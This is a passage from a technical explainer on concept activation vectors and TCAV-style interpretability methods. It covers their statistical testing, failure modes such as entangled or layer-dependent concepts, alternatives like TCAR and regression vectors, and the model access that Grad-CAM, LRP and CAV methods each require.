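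The ordinary score also tends towards extremes near the output. In the small network that predicts whether a student will pass, the logit is a weighted sum of the middle layer's activations, so the gradient at that layer is (1, −2) for every student. Any CAV there therefore has the same sensitivity for all students, and its score can only be 0 or 1. For the CAV (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is −1 and the score is 0. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) also found that scores in real networks moved away from the neutral value in layers closer to the output.

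Concept sensitivity measures the effect of only a very small step along the CAV. Pfau and colleagues' method, RCAV, takes a larger step and measures how much the class probability changes. They compared the two methods on a network trained to detect cancer in images of lymph nodes. They had raised the contrast of the cancerous tissue, so the network could use contrast as a shortcut. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3% and recorded how the prediction changed. RCAV correctly identified which of two images was more sensitive to contrast in 92% of pairs, while TCAV's sensitivities did so in 45%, slightly worse than guessing. In three deeper layers, TCAV reached 68% to 70%.

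Pfau and colleagues' other results cast doubt on their conclusion that the gradient is inaccurate even for small changes. When they increased RCAV's step from 0.1 to 1 and then to 10, the average effect grew tenfold each time, as it would if the gradient were accurate. Even with the smallest step, RCAV ordered 81% of pairs correctly. Part of the gap between RCAV and TCAV may come from their version of TCAV's sensitivity, which they describe as a cosine similarity. A cosine ignores the gradient's length, so it misses part of the difference in how strongly the model's output responds to the concept for two images.

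### Testing against random examples

Any two sets of images produce a CAV, even if both are random, and a single score can be extreme by chance. In the student network, a CAV trained on two random groups of students would almost always score 0 or 1, so a score of 1 from one CAV would be no evidence that its concept matters. Swapping the groups would reverse the CAV and turn a 0 into a 1, so random CAVs average about 0.5 over many runs.

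Kim and colleagues therefore train many CAVs for each concept, typically 500, each with a different batch of random counterexamples. If the concept is meaningful, the scores should be consistent. They use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5 by more than the variation between runs would explain, and they halve the significance threshold to allow for multiple testing. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023) describes a version that repeatedly trains control CAVs to separate one random set from another, then uses the t-test to compare their scores with the concept's.

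Repeating the training matters because a new batch of counterexamples changes the CAV. Suppose the second batch turned the CAV in the worked example by about 16 degrees, from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6). The second input's sensitivity would change from −0.1 to 0.1, and the TCAV score would rise from 0.6 to 0.8.

Using more random counterexamples makes the CAV more stable, but not necessarily the TCAV score. Wenkmann and Garreau trained CAVs with 10 to 300 random counterexamples for networks that process images, tables, text, or images and text together. The variance of the CAVs was roughly inversely proportional to the number of counterexamples, but in most settings the variance of the TCAV score stayed about the same. They attribute this largely to inputs whose sensitivity is close to zero, because the sign of that sensitivity can keep changing even as the CAV becomes more precise.

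Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging the score over several runs, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. Schnoor and colleagues object that dividing a fixed number of examples among many runs makes each CAV noisier. They would use all the examples to train one CAV and then apply their smooth score.

Statistical significance is also a weak standard when there are hundreds of runs. If the scores averaged 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, 500 runs would give a t-value of about 4.5, which is highly significant even though 0.52 is close to the neutral value of 0.5. Repeated runs can't reveal a problem with the concept examples, because every run uses the same ones.

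Pfau and colleagues tested how often TCAV accepts concepts that seem irrelevant. They tried textures for great white sharks and colours for aprons in the image classifier GoogLeNet. TCAV's t-test found a significant effect every time.

They propose a permutation test instead. It shuffles the labels that mark which images show the concept, trains new CAVs on the shuffled data, and counts how often their scores are at least as far from neutral as the real one. The table shows how often each test accepted textures as relevant to sharks, before any correction for multiple testing:

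| Test | With TCAV's sensitivity | With RCAV's larger step |
|---|---|---|
| t-test | 100% | 93% |
| Comparison with random directions | 80% | 40% |
| Permutation test | 60% | 13% |

After correction, RCAV with the permutation test accepted none of the textures or colours. But these percentages are not true error rates, because nobody knows whether GoogLeNet uses texture to recognise sharks. Pfau and colleagues chose pairs that seemed unrelated. The t-test can also reject a high score, as it did for "dotted" on zebras in one layer of GoogLeNet in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

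### The original experiments

Kim and colleagues first checked whether CAVs matched their labels. They sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a CAV for "CEO", and the three most similar pictures showed pinstripes. When they sorted pictures of neckties by similarity to a CAV for "model women", the top three showed women wearing them.

They then applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and to Inception V3, another image classifier. Many of these tests used relative CAVs, whose counterexamples show related concepts instead of random scenes. For "striped", the counterexamples could be dotted and meshed textures, so that the score measures the response to stripes rather than to the other patterns.

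Many results matched common sense. "Red" was important for fire engines, "striped" for zebras and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. Others suggested bias. The concept "female" was highly relevant to aprons, and the score for ping-pong balls depended on race, although neither gender nor race was among the networks' classes. Thirty pictures per concept were enough for TCAV to identify "arms" as more important for dumbbells than the other concepts tested. This agreed with earlier work in which an artificial image that strongly activated a "dumbbell" unit included an arm. These findings are plausible but weak evidence that TCAV is accurate, since nobody had an independent record of what the networks relied on.

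#### Captions on images

In a more controlled experiment, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each image. Each network's training captions had a different level of noise. At zero noise, the caption always named the correct class. At 30% noise, a random word replaced the correct caption on about three images in ten. A network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both.

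To estimate whether each network used the picture or the caption, Kim and colleagues tested it on images without captions. A network whose accuracy stayed high could classify images from the picture alone. They trained picture CAVs on images from each class, and caption CAVs on images in which they had shuffled every pixel outside the caption.

For cabs, accuracy without captions was high at every noise level, and the TCAV score for the picture was also high. For cucumbers, both accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the picture rose as the captions became less reliable. This is the strongest evidence in the original paper because it compares TCAV with a separate measurement. That measurement is approximate, though, because a network that can recognise a cab without a caption might still follow the caption when there is one.

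#### Saliency maps and human judgement

Kim and colleagues used the same networks to test saliency maps (heatmaps of an image's pixels). They recruited 50 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person judged one network, from either the 0% or the 100% noise level, in six tasks, one for each combination of the three classes and two methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task, the participant saw four images with their saliency maps, then rated the importance of the picture and the caption on ten-point scales and their confidence on a five-point scale.

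People shown the maps correctly identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one of the two methods led people to the correct answer, the other did not.

This shows that people can badly misread saliency maps, but it doesn't show that they understand TCAV better, because no group in the experiment judged TCAV scores. The comparison also favours TCAV, which gives one number for a whole class, while the participants had to draw a general conclusion from four images. The experiment didn't include LRP.

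#### Diabetic retinopathy

In the medical experiment, Kim and colleagues examined a network that grades retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy, from level 0 (no disease) to level 4 (most advanced). Doctors base the grade on signs such as microaneurysms and scars from laser treatment. The researchers trained CAVs for these signs and discussed the results with a medical expert.

At level 4, TCAV scores were high for the relevant signs and low for one that isn't used to diagnose that level. At level 1, the score was also relatively high for HMA, a type of aneurysm more typical of level 2. The network often graded level 1 cases as level 2, and its response to HMA could explain these errors. The doctor said she would want to tell the model to give HMA less weight at level 1.

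This is a useful hypothesis about the network's mistakes. To confirm it, Kim and colleagues would have had to change only the HMA in the images, or its representation in the network, and check whether the grades changed.

### Decoding, sensitivity and use

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, separate the question of whether a network represents a concept from whether it uses the concept for its prediction. Sensitivity to a CAV lies between the two, and each claim needs different evidence:

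| Claim | Evidence needed | Does TCAV provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| People can decode the concept from the layer | A classifier recognises the concept in examples it did not train on | Yes, if the user tests the classifier this way |
| The output is sensitive to the CAV's direction | The logit changes along the CAV, with results that differ consistently from those of random CAVs | Yes, for small changes at that layer |
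| The network uses the concept | The output changes when only the concept changes | No |

#### What the classifier shows

In Kim and colleagues' experiments, classifiers recognised simple concepts such as colours accurately in every layer tested, while accuracy for objects and people increased in later layers. These results show which layers contain information about a concept. As Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) note in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, the user trains the classifier separately, so the network may never use that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of unused information left over from earlier processing.

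Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that how accurately a classifier can decode information from a layer does not reliably show whether the network uses that information. They trained an image transformer to count shapes and used classifiers to decode the count from its tokens. They also tested whether the network's answer changed when they copied a token's activations from one image into the processing of another, a technique called activation patching. In the final layers, classifiers decoded the count from tokens for individual shapes with over 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens had no effect. In the middle layers, classifiers decoded the count much less accurately, yet patching the tokens could change the answer from 1 to 2.

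#### What sensitivity adds

A gradient provides information that a classifier's accuracy doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a linear classifier that decodes truth from the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They divided the activations into 16,384 features and ranked them twice, by alignment with the classifier and by the gradient of the model's answer. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

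Removing 16 features that ranked highly for both the classifier and the gradients changed 13% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing 16 that ranked highly only for the classifier changed 6%, and removing 16 random features changed 1%. On statements not used in the ranking, the gap between the first two groups was smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%. This supports combining a classifier with gradients instead of relying on the classifier alone, although the experiment did not test TCAV.

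Schnoor and colleagues go further and treat TCAV as a test of whether the network uses a concept. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) show why this is too strong in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*. They trained a network to distinguish horizontal from vertical bars, using images in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. Changing only a bar's colour didn't change the network's answer, so the network had learned to ignore colour, but the TCAV score for colour was still 1.0.

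Goyal and colleagues suggest that the correlation between colour and orientation misled TCAV. A layer with two units shows how this could happen. The first unit is 1 for vertical bars and 0 for horizontal ones, and the second is 1 for green and 0 for red. The logit for "vertical" depends only on the first unit, so its gradient is (1, 0). If both orientations are equally common, 90% of the green bars are vertical, but only 10% of the red ones are. The difference between the average activations for green and red is therefore (0.8, 1), which gives a CAV for "green" of (0.62, 0.78) when scaled to unit length. Because this CAV also contains information about orientation, every image has a sensitivity of 0.62 and the TCAV score is 1.

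*Cause and Effect* (2021) reports a similar result for AlexNet, an image classifier. No dog picture in its training data was captioned "cat", yet the sensitivity of "dog" to the "cat" caption was positive for every image tested.

#### When the CAV misses a concept the network uses

A CAV can also give the wrong sign for a concept that affects the output. Suppose a concept raises only the first of two units, while brightness raises and lowers both. A classifier can cancel the effect of brightness by subtracting the second unit from the first, so the CAV points along (1, −1). If the logit's gradient is (1, 2), adding the concept raises the logit, but the sensitivity to the CAV is −0.71.

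*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) found errors of this kind on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial images designed so that networks must use particular body parts. For some images, CAVs from classifiers gave the concept "wing" a negative overall sensitivity in VGG16. CAVs based on how the activations vary with the concept, much like the difference between averages, correctly gave positive sensitivities. But this approach isn't always more reliable, since the difference between averages failed in the two-unit example with coloured bars.

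#### How to test for use

The most direct way to test whether a network uses a concept is to change the concept and nothing else. Goyal and colleagues define the causal concept effect as the network's average output with the concept present minus its average output with the concept absent, when everything else is held fixed. They could calculate this exactly for the bars by recolouring them. For photographs, they trained a generative model to produce pairs of images meant to differ only in the concept. The generative model can also learn correlations from its training data, so it may change other things too.

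It is often easier to intervene on the activations by moving them along the CAV and running the rest of the network. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) recommends using such interventions to tune linear classifiers that predict numerical quantities, rather than tuning for accuracy alone. A successful intervention shows that the network responds to the direction, but the direction may still combine several concepts, as it did for the coloured bars.

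## What concept vectors need from the layer and the examples

Any two sets of examples produce a CAV, so the name "striped" describes the images the user collected and may not describe the vector. The name fits only if the layer's activations move in roughly the same direction whenever stripes appear and the two sets of images differ in little besides stripes. TCAV also needs a differentiable path from the layer to the logit, because it multiplies the CAV by a gradient.

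### The path from the layer to the logit

Ordinary neural networks have a differentiable path from a layer's activations to the output, but a model that uses a decision tree to make the final prediction from those activations does not. The user could still train a CAV on the activations, but a tiny step along it would almost never change the tree's prediction. Nearly every concept sensitivity would therefore be zero, and so would the TCAV score, whatever the concept.

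The path from a layer to the logit can also be too simple for TCAV. In the small network that predicts whether a student will pass, the gradient is the same for every input, so a TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. The same happens at any layer with only linear steps between it and the logit. Nicolson and colleagues don't use TCAV on the last convolutional block of ResNet-50 for this reason, since only an average over image positions and a weighted sum follow it.

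The sensitivity itself is still correct in such a layer, even for large steps, and only the fraction of positive inputs is uninformative. Averaging over several CAVs can hide this. If 21 of 30 CAVs for a concept score 1 and the other nine score 0, the average of 0.7 is the fraction of CAVs with positive sensitivity, but it can be mistaken for an effect on 70% of the images.

Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2020), in *Concept attribution*, report scores that fit this pattern. Their network had one hidden layer and distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s. The TCAV score was 1 for the digit's elongation and 0 for its area and perimeter. They conclude that TCAV identified only elongation as relevant. But a score of 0 can be as strong a result as a score of 1, and here it probably means that a larger area always counted against "1". Their alternative score, which can be negative, is consistent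 with this reading.

Classifiers recognise complex concepts less accurately in early layers, so Nicolson and colleagues focus on later layers and on CAVs whose classifiers reach at least 90% accuracy on new examples.

### Concepts that don't lie along a line

A network can separate its classes perfectly without having a single direction for a concept that some of them share. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar) gives the example of a network that recognises tigers, zebras, lions and cows. Suppose a layer has two units, with tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can cut off any one corner of this square, so a weighted sum of the two units can pick out each animal. But the two striped animals are at opposite corners, so no straight line separates them from the other two. The average activations of striped and unstriped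 animals are both (0, 0), so the difference between the averages is zero and has no direction.

Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a region. They measure a point's average closeness to the concept examples in the layer's activation space and subtract its average closeness to the counterexamples. The difference is positive where concept examples predominate. In practice, they draw the region's boundary with a support vector classifier, which allows curved boundaries and doesn't need to compare each new point with every example. Their TCAR score is the fraction of a class's inputs whose activations fall inside the region. In the example, it would be 1 for tigers and zebras and 0 for lions and cows.

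They tested the method on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and photographs of birds. With 200 examples of each concept and 200 counterexamples, the curved boundaries recognised concepts more accurately than straight ones, especially in the deeper layers. They also compared both scores with the true share of each class that shows the concept, according to human labels:

| Dataset | Correlation of TCAR with the true share | Correlation of TCAV with the true share |
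|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

This comparison strongly favours TCAR because TCAR directly estimates that share, whereas TCAV estimates how the output responds to the concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar also took both scores from the layer just before the output, where TCAV is least informative.

Because TCAR doesn't use the gradient, its score shows that people can decode a concept from the layer, and how common the concept is in a class, but not whether the prediction depends on it. In the experiment with coloured bars, 90% of the vertical bars were green, so a region that recognised green perfectly would give green a TCAR score of 0.9 for vertical bars, even though the network ignored colour.

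The same gap affects their medical example. They trained a network to predict deaths from prostate cancer using a dataset of 171,942 men, and found that classifiers could recognise the five standard cancer grades from its activations with 90% to 100% accuracy. They take this as a sign that the network rediscovered the grading system. But doctors calculate the grade from two tissue scores that were among the network's inputs, so the activations may simply have preserved those scores. The classifiers were also linear, so their accuracy isn't evidence that the grades needed a curved boundary.

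### Concepts that come in degrees

Many medical signs are measurements rather than things that are present or absent. The nuclei of cancer cells, for example, tend to be larger than normal, and any cut-off between "large" and "small" would discard information. Graziani and colleagues therefore replace the classifier with a linear regression. The user supplies a measurement c(x) for each example image x, such as the area of the nuclei in pixels, and the regression looks for the vector v that satisfies

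c(x) ≈ v · f(x)

as closely as possible, where f(x) is the layer's activations. Scaled to unit length, v is a regression concept vector. It points in the direction in which the measurement increases fastest, and the user can calculate concept sensitivities with it as with any CAV.

The regression can also be checked with R², which measures how well it predicts the measurement for new images. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average. Graziani and colleagues tested six measurements on a network that detects breast cancer in tissue images, using 300 images with hand-drawn outlines of the nuclei. For the area of the nuclei and three measures of texture, R² reached 0.60 to 0.70 in the deepest layer they tested. They dropped the other two measurements because R² was low and varied widely between repetitions.

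They summarise a class with R² times the average sensitivity divided by the standard deviation of the sensitivities, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Unlike the TCAV score, this score takes the size of each sensitivity into account, so the two can disagree. For the area of the nuclei, the TCAV score was 0.34, so most sensitivities were not positive, but the new score was 0.10, so the positive sensitivities must have been larger on average. In layers where the logit is linear, every sensitivity of the logit is the same, so the standard deviation is zero and the new score is infinite.

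Regression requires a measurement for every example, which for nuclei means outlining them by hand or with another program. It also can't separate measurements that vary together. In the network for 0s and 1s, the vectors for elongation and perimeter pointed in nearly opposite directions, 174 degrees apart, because 1s are more elongated than 0s and have shorter outlines. Both regressions had an R² of 0.91, so a good fit doesn't show that regression has separated the measurements.

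### The direction that a classifier finds

Even if a concept lies along a line, the best linear classifier may not point along it. Suppose a concept raises one unit by 10 and another by 1, so its true direction is (10, 1). Unrelated variation has a variance of 100 in the first unit and 1 in the second. If this variation is independent between the units, the best linear classifier divides each unit's change by its variance, which gives weights of 0.1 and 1. The CAV therefore points almost entirely along the second unit, about 79 degrees away from the true direction.

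*Navigating Neural Space* proposes a pattern-based CAV to correct this. A classifier predicts the concept label from the activations. The pattern-based method does the reverse and asks how each unit's activation changes with the label:

pattern-based CAV = cov(a, t) / var(t)

Here a is the layer's activations, and t is 1 for images with the concept and −1 for the others. The result points in the same direction as the difference between the two groups' average activations. In the example this direction is (10, 1), which is correct.

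The experiments used pairs of images that differed only in the concept, so the change in activations within each pair showed the true direction. The concepts were a timestamp added to photographs of skin, extra brightness in X-rays of hands, and a body part of an artificial bird. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and for all three concepts, pattern-based CAVs were closer to the true direction than CAVs from classifiers, although the classifiers better separated images with the concept from images without it. Rescaling the units before training brought the classifiers' CAVs closer to the true direction, but not as close as the pattern-based ones.

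A user who chooses the most accurate classifier may therefore get a worse direction for measuring sensitivity. But the pattern-based method corrects only for unrelated variation, so it would not have helped with the coloured bars.

### Layers that disagree

Nicolson and colleagues created Elements, a set of artificial images, to study CAVs in networks whose behaviour they could largely predict. Each image shows four objects, each with a colour, a shape and a texture. The classes are combinations of two or three of these properties, such as "striped squares" or "spotted cyan triangles". The simpler version of the dataset has three colours, four shapes and three textures, which makes 69 classes. Because every combination is a separate class, a network can be accurate only if it uses the properties correctly. A network with six convolutional layers reached 99.98% accuracy on the standard version.

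Nicolson and colleagues first asked whether CAVs for the same concept mean the same thing in different layers. They call two CAVs consistent if adding the first to the earlier layer's activations always has exactly the same effect as adding the second to the later layer's. A single ReLU is enough to prevent this. Adding 1 to a unit's input sum raises its activation by 1 if the sum was 2, by 0.5 if it was −0.5, and not at all if it was −3. No single vector added to the later layer's activations can match all three changes. Nicolson and colleagues prove that exact consistency is possible only if the path between the layers is linear, apart from a component that repeats with each step along the CAV.

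This definition is so strict that almost any pair of CAVs will fail to meet it, so the measured degree of consistency is more informative. In ResNet-50, "striped" CAVs from different layers were more consistent than random ones but less consistent than a vector optimised to match, and even that vector didn't match exactly. Images generated to fit the CAVs for "car" suggest one reason for the inconsistency, as those from early layers showed box-like shapes and those from later layers showed recognisable parts of cars.

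Differences between layers can reverse a TCAV result. In one Elements network, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" when measured in the fourth layer and a negative influence when measured in the fifth. In ResNet-50, "striped" made tigers and leopards more likely when measured in a late layer, but had no effect when measured in earlier layers. This happened even though the classifiers for "striped" were more than 96% accurate in every layer tested.

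To find out how common such disagreements are, Nicolson and colleagues calculated a consistency score from the share of layers in which the TCAV score is above neutral. The consistency score is 1 if the direction is the same in all layers, 0.5 if six of eight layers are on one side, and 0 if the layers are evenly split. It averaged 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a selection of concepts and classes in ResNet-50, but 23% of the combinations in Elements and 14% in ResNet-50 scored 0.5 or less.

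One recommendation is to create CAVs in several layers. This shows when a result depends on the layer, but not which layer is right. Someone who tests many layers could also report only the one that gives the desired answer.

### Related concepts

A CAV is entangled if it also separates examples of a different concept. To study how this arises, Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of Elements and compared the CAVs for "red" and "triangle":

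| Training images | Similarity of the two CAVs |
|---|---|
| Every combination of properties is equally likely | No positive association |
| Only triangles can be red, but triangles can have other colours | Slightly positive |
| All red objects are triangles, and all triangles are red | Almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept |

They then calculated TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles". In the first network, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers. In the second, "red" had a high score too. That network recognised all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle, whatever its colour, so Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably didn't use red and that the score was misleading.

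The conclusion is plausible but not certain. In the second version, a red striped object is always a triangle, so red is evidence for the class, and a network could give it some weight without making mistakes. One could test this directly by showing the network a red striped square and checking whether its score for "striped triangles" rises.

CAVs for concepts that exclude each other tend to point away from each other. The CAV for "red" in Elements also meant "not green" and "not blue". The effect was weaker with six colours than with three, as expected from simple geometry. If a layer had one unit for each colour and all colours were equally common, the cosine similarity between two colours' CAVs would be −0.5 with three colours and −0.2 with six.

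Entanglement can also come from the user's examples. In ResNet-50, the CAV for "sidewalk" was similar to the one for "hedge", and many of the hedge pictures showed a path or road beside the hedge. Better pictures could fix this, but they wouldn't help if the network had learned to represent two concepts together. Nicolson and colleagues recommend comparing the CAVs of related concepts and checking that the similarities make sense before interpreting any scores.

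### Location in the image

A convolutional layer has a separate set of activations for each position in the image. The usual method joins them into one long vector, so the CAV also has separate entries for each position. Suppose a layer has a single channel for stripes and two positions, left and right. If stripes appear only on the left in the examples, the CAV is (1, 0). A class that depends on stripes on the right has a gradient of (0, 1), so its concept sensitivity is zero even though it depends entirely on stripes.

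Nicolson and colleagues show this by mapping the length of the CAV's entries at each position. The average map was even when the concept appeared all over the example images, and strongest on one side when the concept appeared only on that side. Single CAVs had uneven maps despite balanced examples, but the unevenness averaged out over many CAVs.

CAVs can depend on a concept's location in the image, so they can reveal that a network responds to the concept only in certain places. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network with classes such as "striped triangles on the left" and made separate CAVs for stripes on each side. For this class, stripes on the left had high TCAV scores, while stripes on the right often scored no differently from random CAVs. In a preliminary test on an image transformer, the scores also depended on location, but much less than in ResNet-50.

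They also reviewed papers that used CAVs in medical imaging and computer vision. Almost none checked for disagreement between layers, entanglement or dependence on location. They then applied all three checks to a skin-cancer classifier.

Graziani and colleagues remove information about location by pooling, which replaces each channel's activations with their average or maximum over the image. This also shrinks the vector, which can otherwise have millions of entries. In the deepest layer of the breast-cancer network, taking the maximum raised R² for the area of the nuclei from 0.46 to 0.60. Their results support pooling only for later layers, although they conclude that it helps for all concepts. With average pooling, R² fell from about 0.3 to zero in the first two layers they tested. Pooling also makes it impossible to detect that a network responds to a concept on only one side of the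 image.

### Choosing the examples

The counterexamples affect a CAV as much as the concept examples do. Suppose two unrelated concepts have average activations of (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the counterexamples average (0, 0), the two CAVs are at right angles. If the counterexamples average (−2, −2), perhaps because they are all unusually dark, the CAVs become (3, 2) and (2, 3) before scaling, with a cosine similarity of 0.92. They are similar mostly because both sets of concept examples are brighter than the counterexamples. Nicolson and colleagues suspect a similar effect in their skin-cancer experiment.

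A CAV also depends on where its concept examples come from. Wenkmann and Garreau cite Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023), who found that CAVs for the same concept could have low cosine similarity if they came from different image collections. A user can test for this by training a second CAV on examples from another source. If the two CAVs point in different directions, at least one of them contains something other than the concept.

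The number of examples needed depends on the size of the layer. If a layer has at least as many units as there are examples, a linear classifier can usually separate the examples perfectly into any two sets, even random ones. Training accuracy is then meaningless, and only accuracy on new examples shows that the classifier has found something general.

Wenkmann and Garreau found that, for a fixed set of concept examples, a CAV's variance falls in inverse proportion to the number of random counterexamples. They chose this case because random images are easier to get than labelled ones. Broden, a widely used collection, has about 50 images for a typical concept. With enough counterexamples, the CAV settles on a fixed direction, but that direction still depends on the concept examples and could be wrong.

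Having few concept examples limits the precision of a CAV, even when there are many counterexamples. Suppose the CAV is the difference between the two sets' average activations, and each activation has the same variance, σ², in both sets. If the user collected both sets again, each entry of the CAV would have a variance of σ²(1/n + 1/N), where n is the number of concept examples and N the number of counterexamples. With 50 of each, this is 0.04σ². Increasing the counterexamples to 5,000 only reduces it to about 0.02σ², which is also the variance with 100 of each. Once counterexamples are plentiful, it is more useful to collect more concept examples.

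### Automatic concept discovery

Collecting examples is the most laborious part of the method, and it limits the user to concepts someone has thought of. Ghorbani and colleagues tried to remove this limit with ACE (automatic concept-based explanations). According to Lee and colleagues, ACE takes images of a single class, cuts them into segments of several sizes and groups similar segments together. TCAV then uses each group as a set of concept examples. For zebras, one group might contain patches of striped coat and another patches of grass.

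The groups have no names, so a person has to decide what the segments in each one have in common. This moves the human judgement from before the test to after it, when the person already knows which groups scored highly. A group may mix several concepts or correspond to none. Because the method works with pieces of images, it is poorly suited to concepts that involve the whole image, such as symmetry or the number of animals.

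### Concept directions in language models

Researchers also change traits such as honesty or sentiment in a language model's writing by adding a concept vector to its activations, or subtracting one, while it generates text. Wenkmann and Garreau cite this steering as a use of CAVs beyond explanation. Entanglement is also a problem here, as with other interventions along a CAV. If the examples of honest text are also more formal, the vector may make the model more formal as well as more honest.

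Choosing the layer and examples raises the same questions for language models as for images. A transformer has separate activations for every token, so the user must choose a token or average over all of them, as with positions in an image. But the last-layer argument doesn't apply exactly to most language models, because they usually have a layer normalisation between the last block and the logits. Its effect depends on the input, so the gradient can vary too.

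A CAV can be computed without counterexamples. In a study of classifiers for abusive language, Nejadgholi and colleagues used the average activations of the concept examples as the CAV. Lee and colleagues explain that this reduces the influence of randomly chosen counterexamples. However, the average also contains whatever all texts have in common. If two opposite concepts have averages of (10, 1) and (10, −1), the cosine similarity of their CAVs is 0.98. Subtracting the average of ordinary text would remove the shared part, but the user would then have to choose the ordinary text.

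## Access to weights, activations and gradients

Fitting a CAV requires a layer's activations as well as good concept examples, and the model's owner may not release the activations. LRP needs more access than this, while LIME and SHAP need less. The table lists what the user must obtain from the model for each method. Running a network always uses its weights, but the user doesn't always have to see them.

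| Method | Outputs | Activations | Gradients | Weights | Restrictions on architecture | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, SHAP (general version) | Yes, for many altered inputs | No | No | No | None | No |
| Original class activation mapping | Only to choose the class | Last convolutional layer | No | Output layer | Global average pooling just before the output layer | Yes, if the network has a different design |
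| Grad-CAM | Only to choose the class | One convolutional layer | At that layer | No | Convolutional layer with a differentiable path to the score | No |
| LRP | The score to explain | Every layer on the path | No, though software often reuses the gradient's backward pass | Every layer on the path | A rule for every operation | No |
| Fitting a CAV | No | One layer | No | No | A layer that represents the concept roughly along a line | No |
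| TCAV score | No | One layer | At that layer | No | Differentiable path from the layer to the logit | No |
| RCAV | Yes | One layer, which the user must also be able to change | No | No | As for fitting a CAV | No |

LRP sometimes needs less than the table suggests. In a ReLU network, the basic rule gives the same result as gradient times input, so the gradient at the input is enough. The gamma rule is harder to replace because it treats positive and negative weights differently. For transformers, programs such as LXT work by "patching the backward pass" (*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, 2026). The user must therefore be able to change how the model runs, which an interface that returned only ordinary gradients would not allow.

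### From class activation mapping to Grad-CAM

In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) designed class activation mapping for image classifiers that end in global average pooling, a strict requirement that a later method removed. This pooling replaces each channel of the last convolutional layer with its average over the image. The output layer then multiplies each average by a weight and adds up the results to get the class score.

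Suppose the layer has two channels and two positions, left and right. The first channel's activations are 4 and 0, the second's are 1 and 3, and their weights for the class "dog" are 2 and −1. Both channels average 2, so the score is 2 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 2. Applying the weights at each position before averaging gives 2 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 7 on the left and 2 × 0 − 1 × 3 = −3 on the right. These two numbers are the heatmap, and their average is also 2.

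The method works because a single weight connects each channel to each class. AlexNet and VGGnet had several dense layers between the channels and the classes, so no such weight existed. Zhou and colleagues removed those layers, added a convolutional layer and global average pooling, and trained the altered networks further on 1.3 million images. GoogLeNet already had the pooling, but they removed some of its later layers to get a heatmap of 14 × 14 positions instead of 7 × 7.

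| Network | Error before the change | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| VGGnet | 31.2% | 33.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.9% | 35.0% |
| AlexNet | 42.6% | 51.1% |
| AlexNet with two extra convolutional layers | 42.6% | 44.9% |

Zhou and colleagues describe the loss as 1–2% in most cases, which roughly fits their other measure, where an answer counts as correct if the right class is among the network's first five guesses. The losses in the table are larger. *Weakly-supervised localization of diabetic retinopathy lesions in retinal fundus images* (2017), which adapted a network for class activation mapping, also reports that removing the network's dense layers lowered its accuracy.

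*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) replaces the missing weight with a gradient. It calculates how fast the class score changes with each activation in a channel, then uses the average of these gradients over all positions as the channel's weight. In the example, the gradients are 1 for the first channel and −0.5 for the second, so the heatmap is 3.5 and −1.5, half the original values. Grad-CAM then replaces negative values with zero so that the heatmap shows only the evidence for the class.

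Grad-CAM works with any differentiable path from the convolutional layer to the score, so the user can leave the network as it is. VGG-16 kept its classification error of 30.4%, while the version altered for class activation mapping had an error of 33.4%. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM had a slightly lower localization error than class activation mapping when they counted only the first guess (56.5% against 57.2%), but a slightly higher one when they counted five guesses (46.4% against 45.1%).

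Grad-CAM is only approximate when more ReLU layers lie between the convolutional layer and the score. It uses one average gradient per channel to approximate what those layers do, and the heatmap may not average to the score.

### How well the viewpoint's phrase fits

Swamy and colleagues write that in-hoc methods such as LRP and concept activation vectors "require specific model architectures or access to model weights". The architecture requirement applies more to the original class activation mapping than to LRP or TCAV.

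LRP requires both a suitable architecture and access to the model's internals. In 2020, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* described the architectural condition as a standard sequence of layers, such as convolution, ReLU and pooling, or a model that can be converted into one. For example, some clustering models, including k-means, can be rewritten as neural networks without retraining, and LRP can then explain why a data point belongs to a cluster. Newer rules have weakened the architectural condition, but LRP still needs access to the internals. Even the program by Lee and Millan Arias needs the full computation graph.

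TCAV works with any architecture that has a differentiable path from the chosen layer to the logit, and the user needs activations and gradients but not weights. In practice, releasing the weights makes both available, and owners who withhold weights usually withhold activations and gradients too. A buyer negotiating with such a vendor could ask for the activations and gradients from a single layer, which is a much smaller concession than releasing the model.

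### Buying a model through an interface

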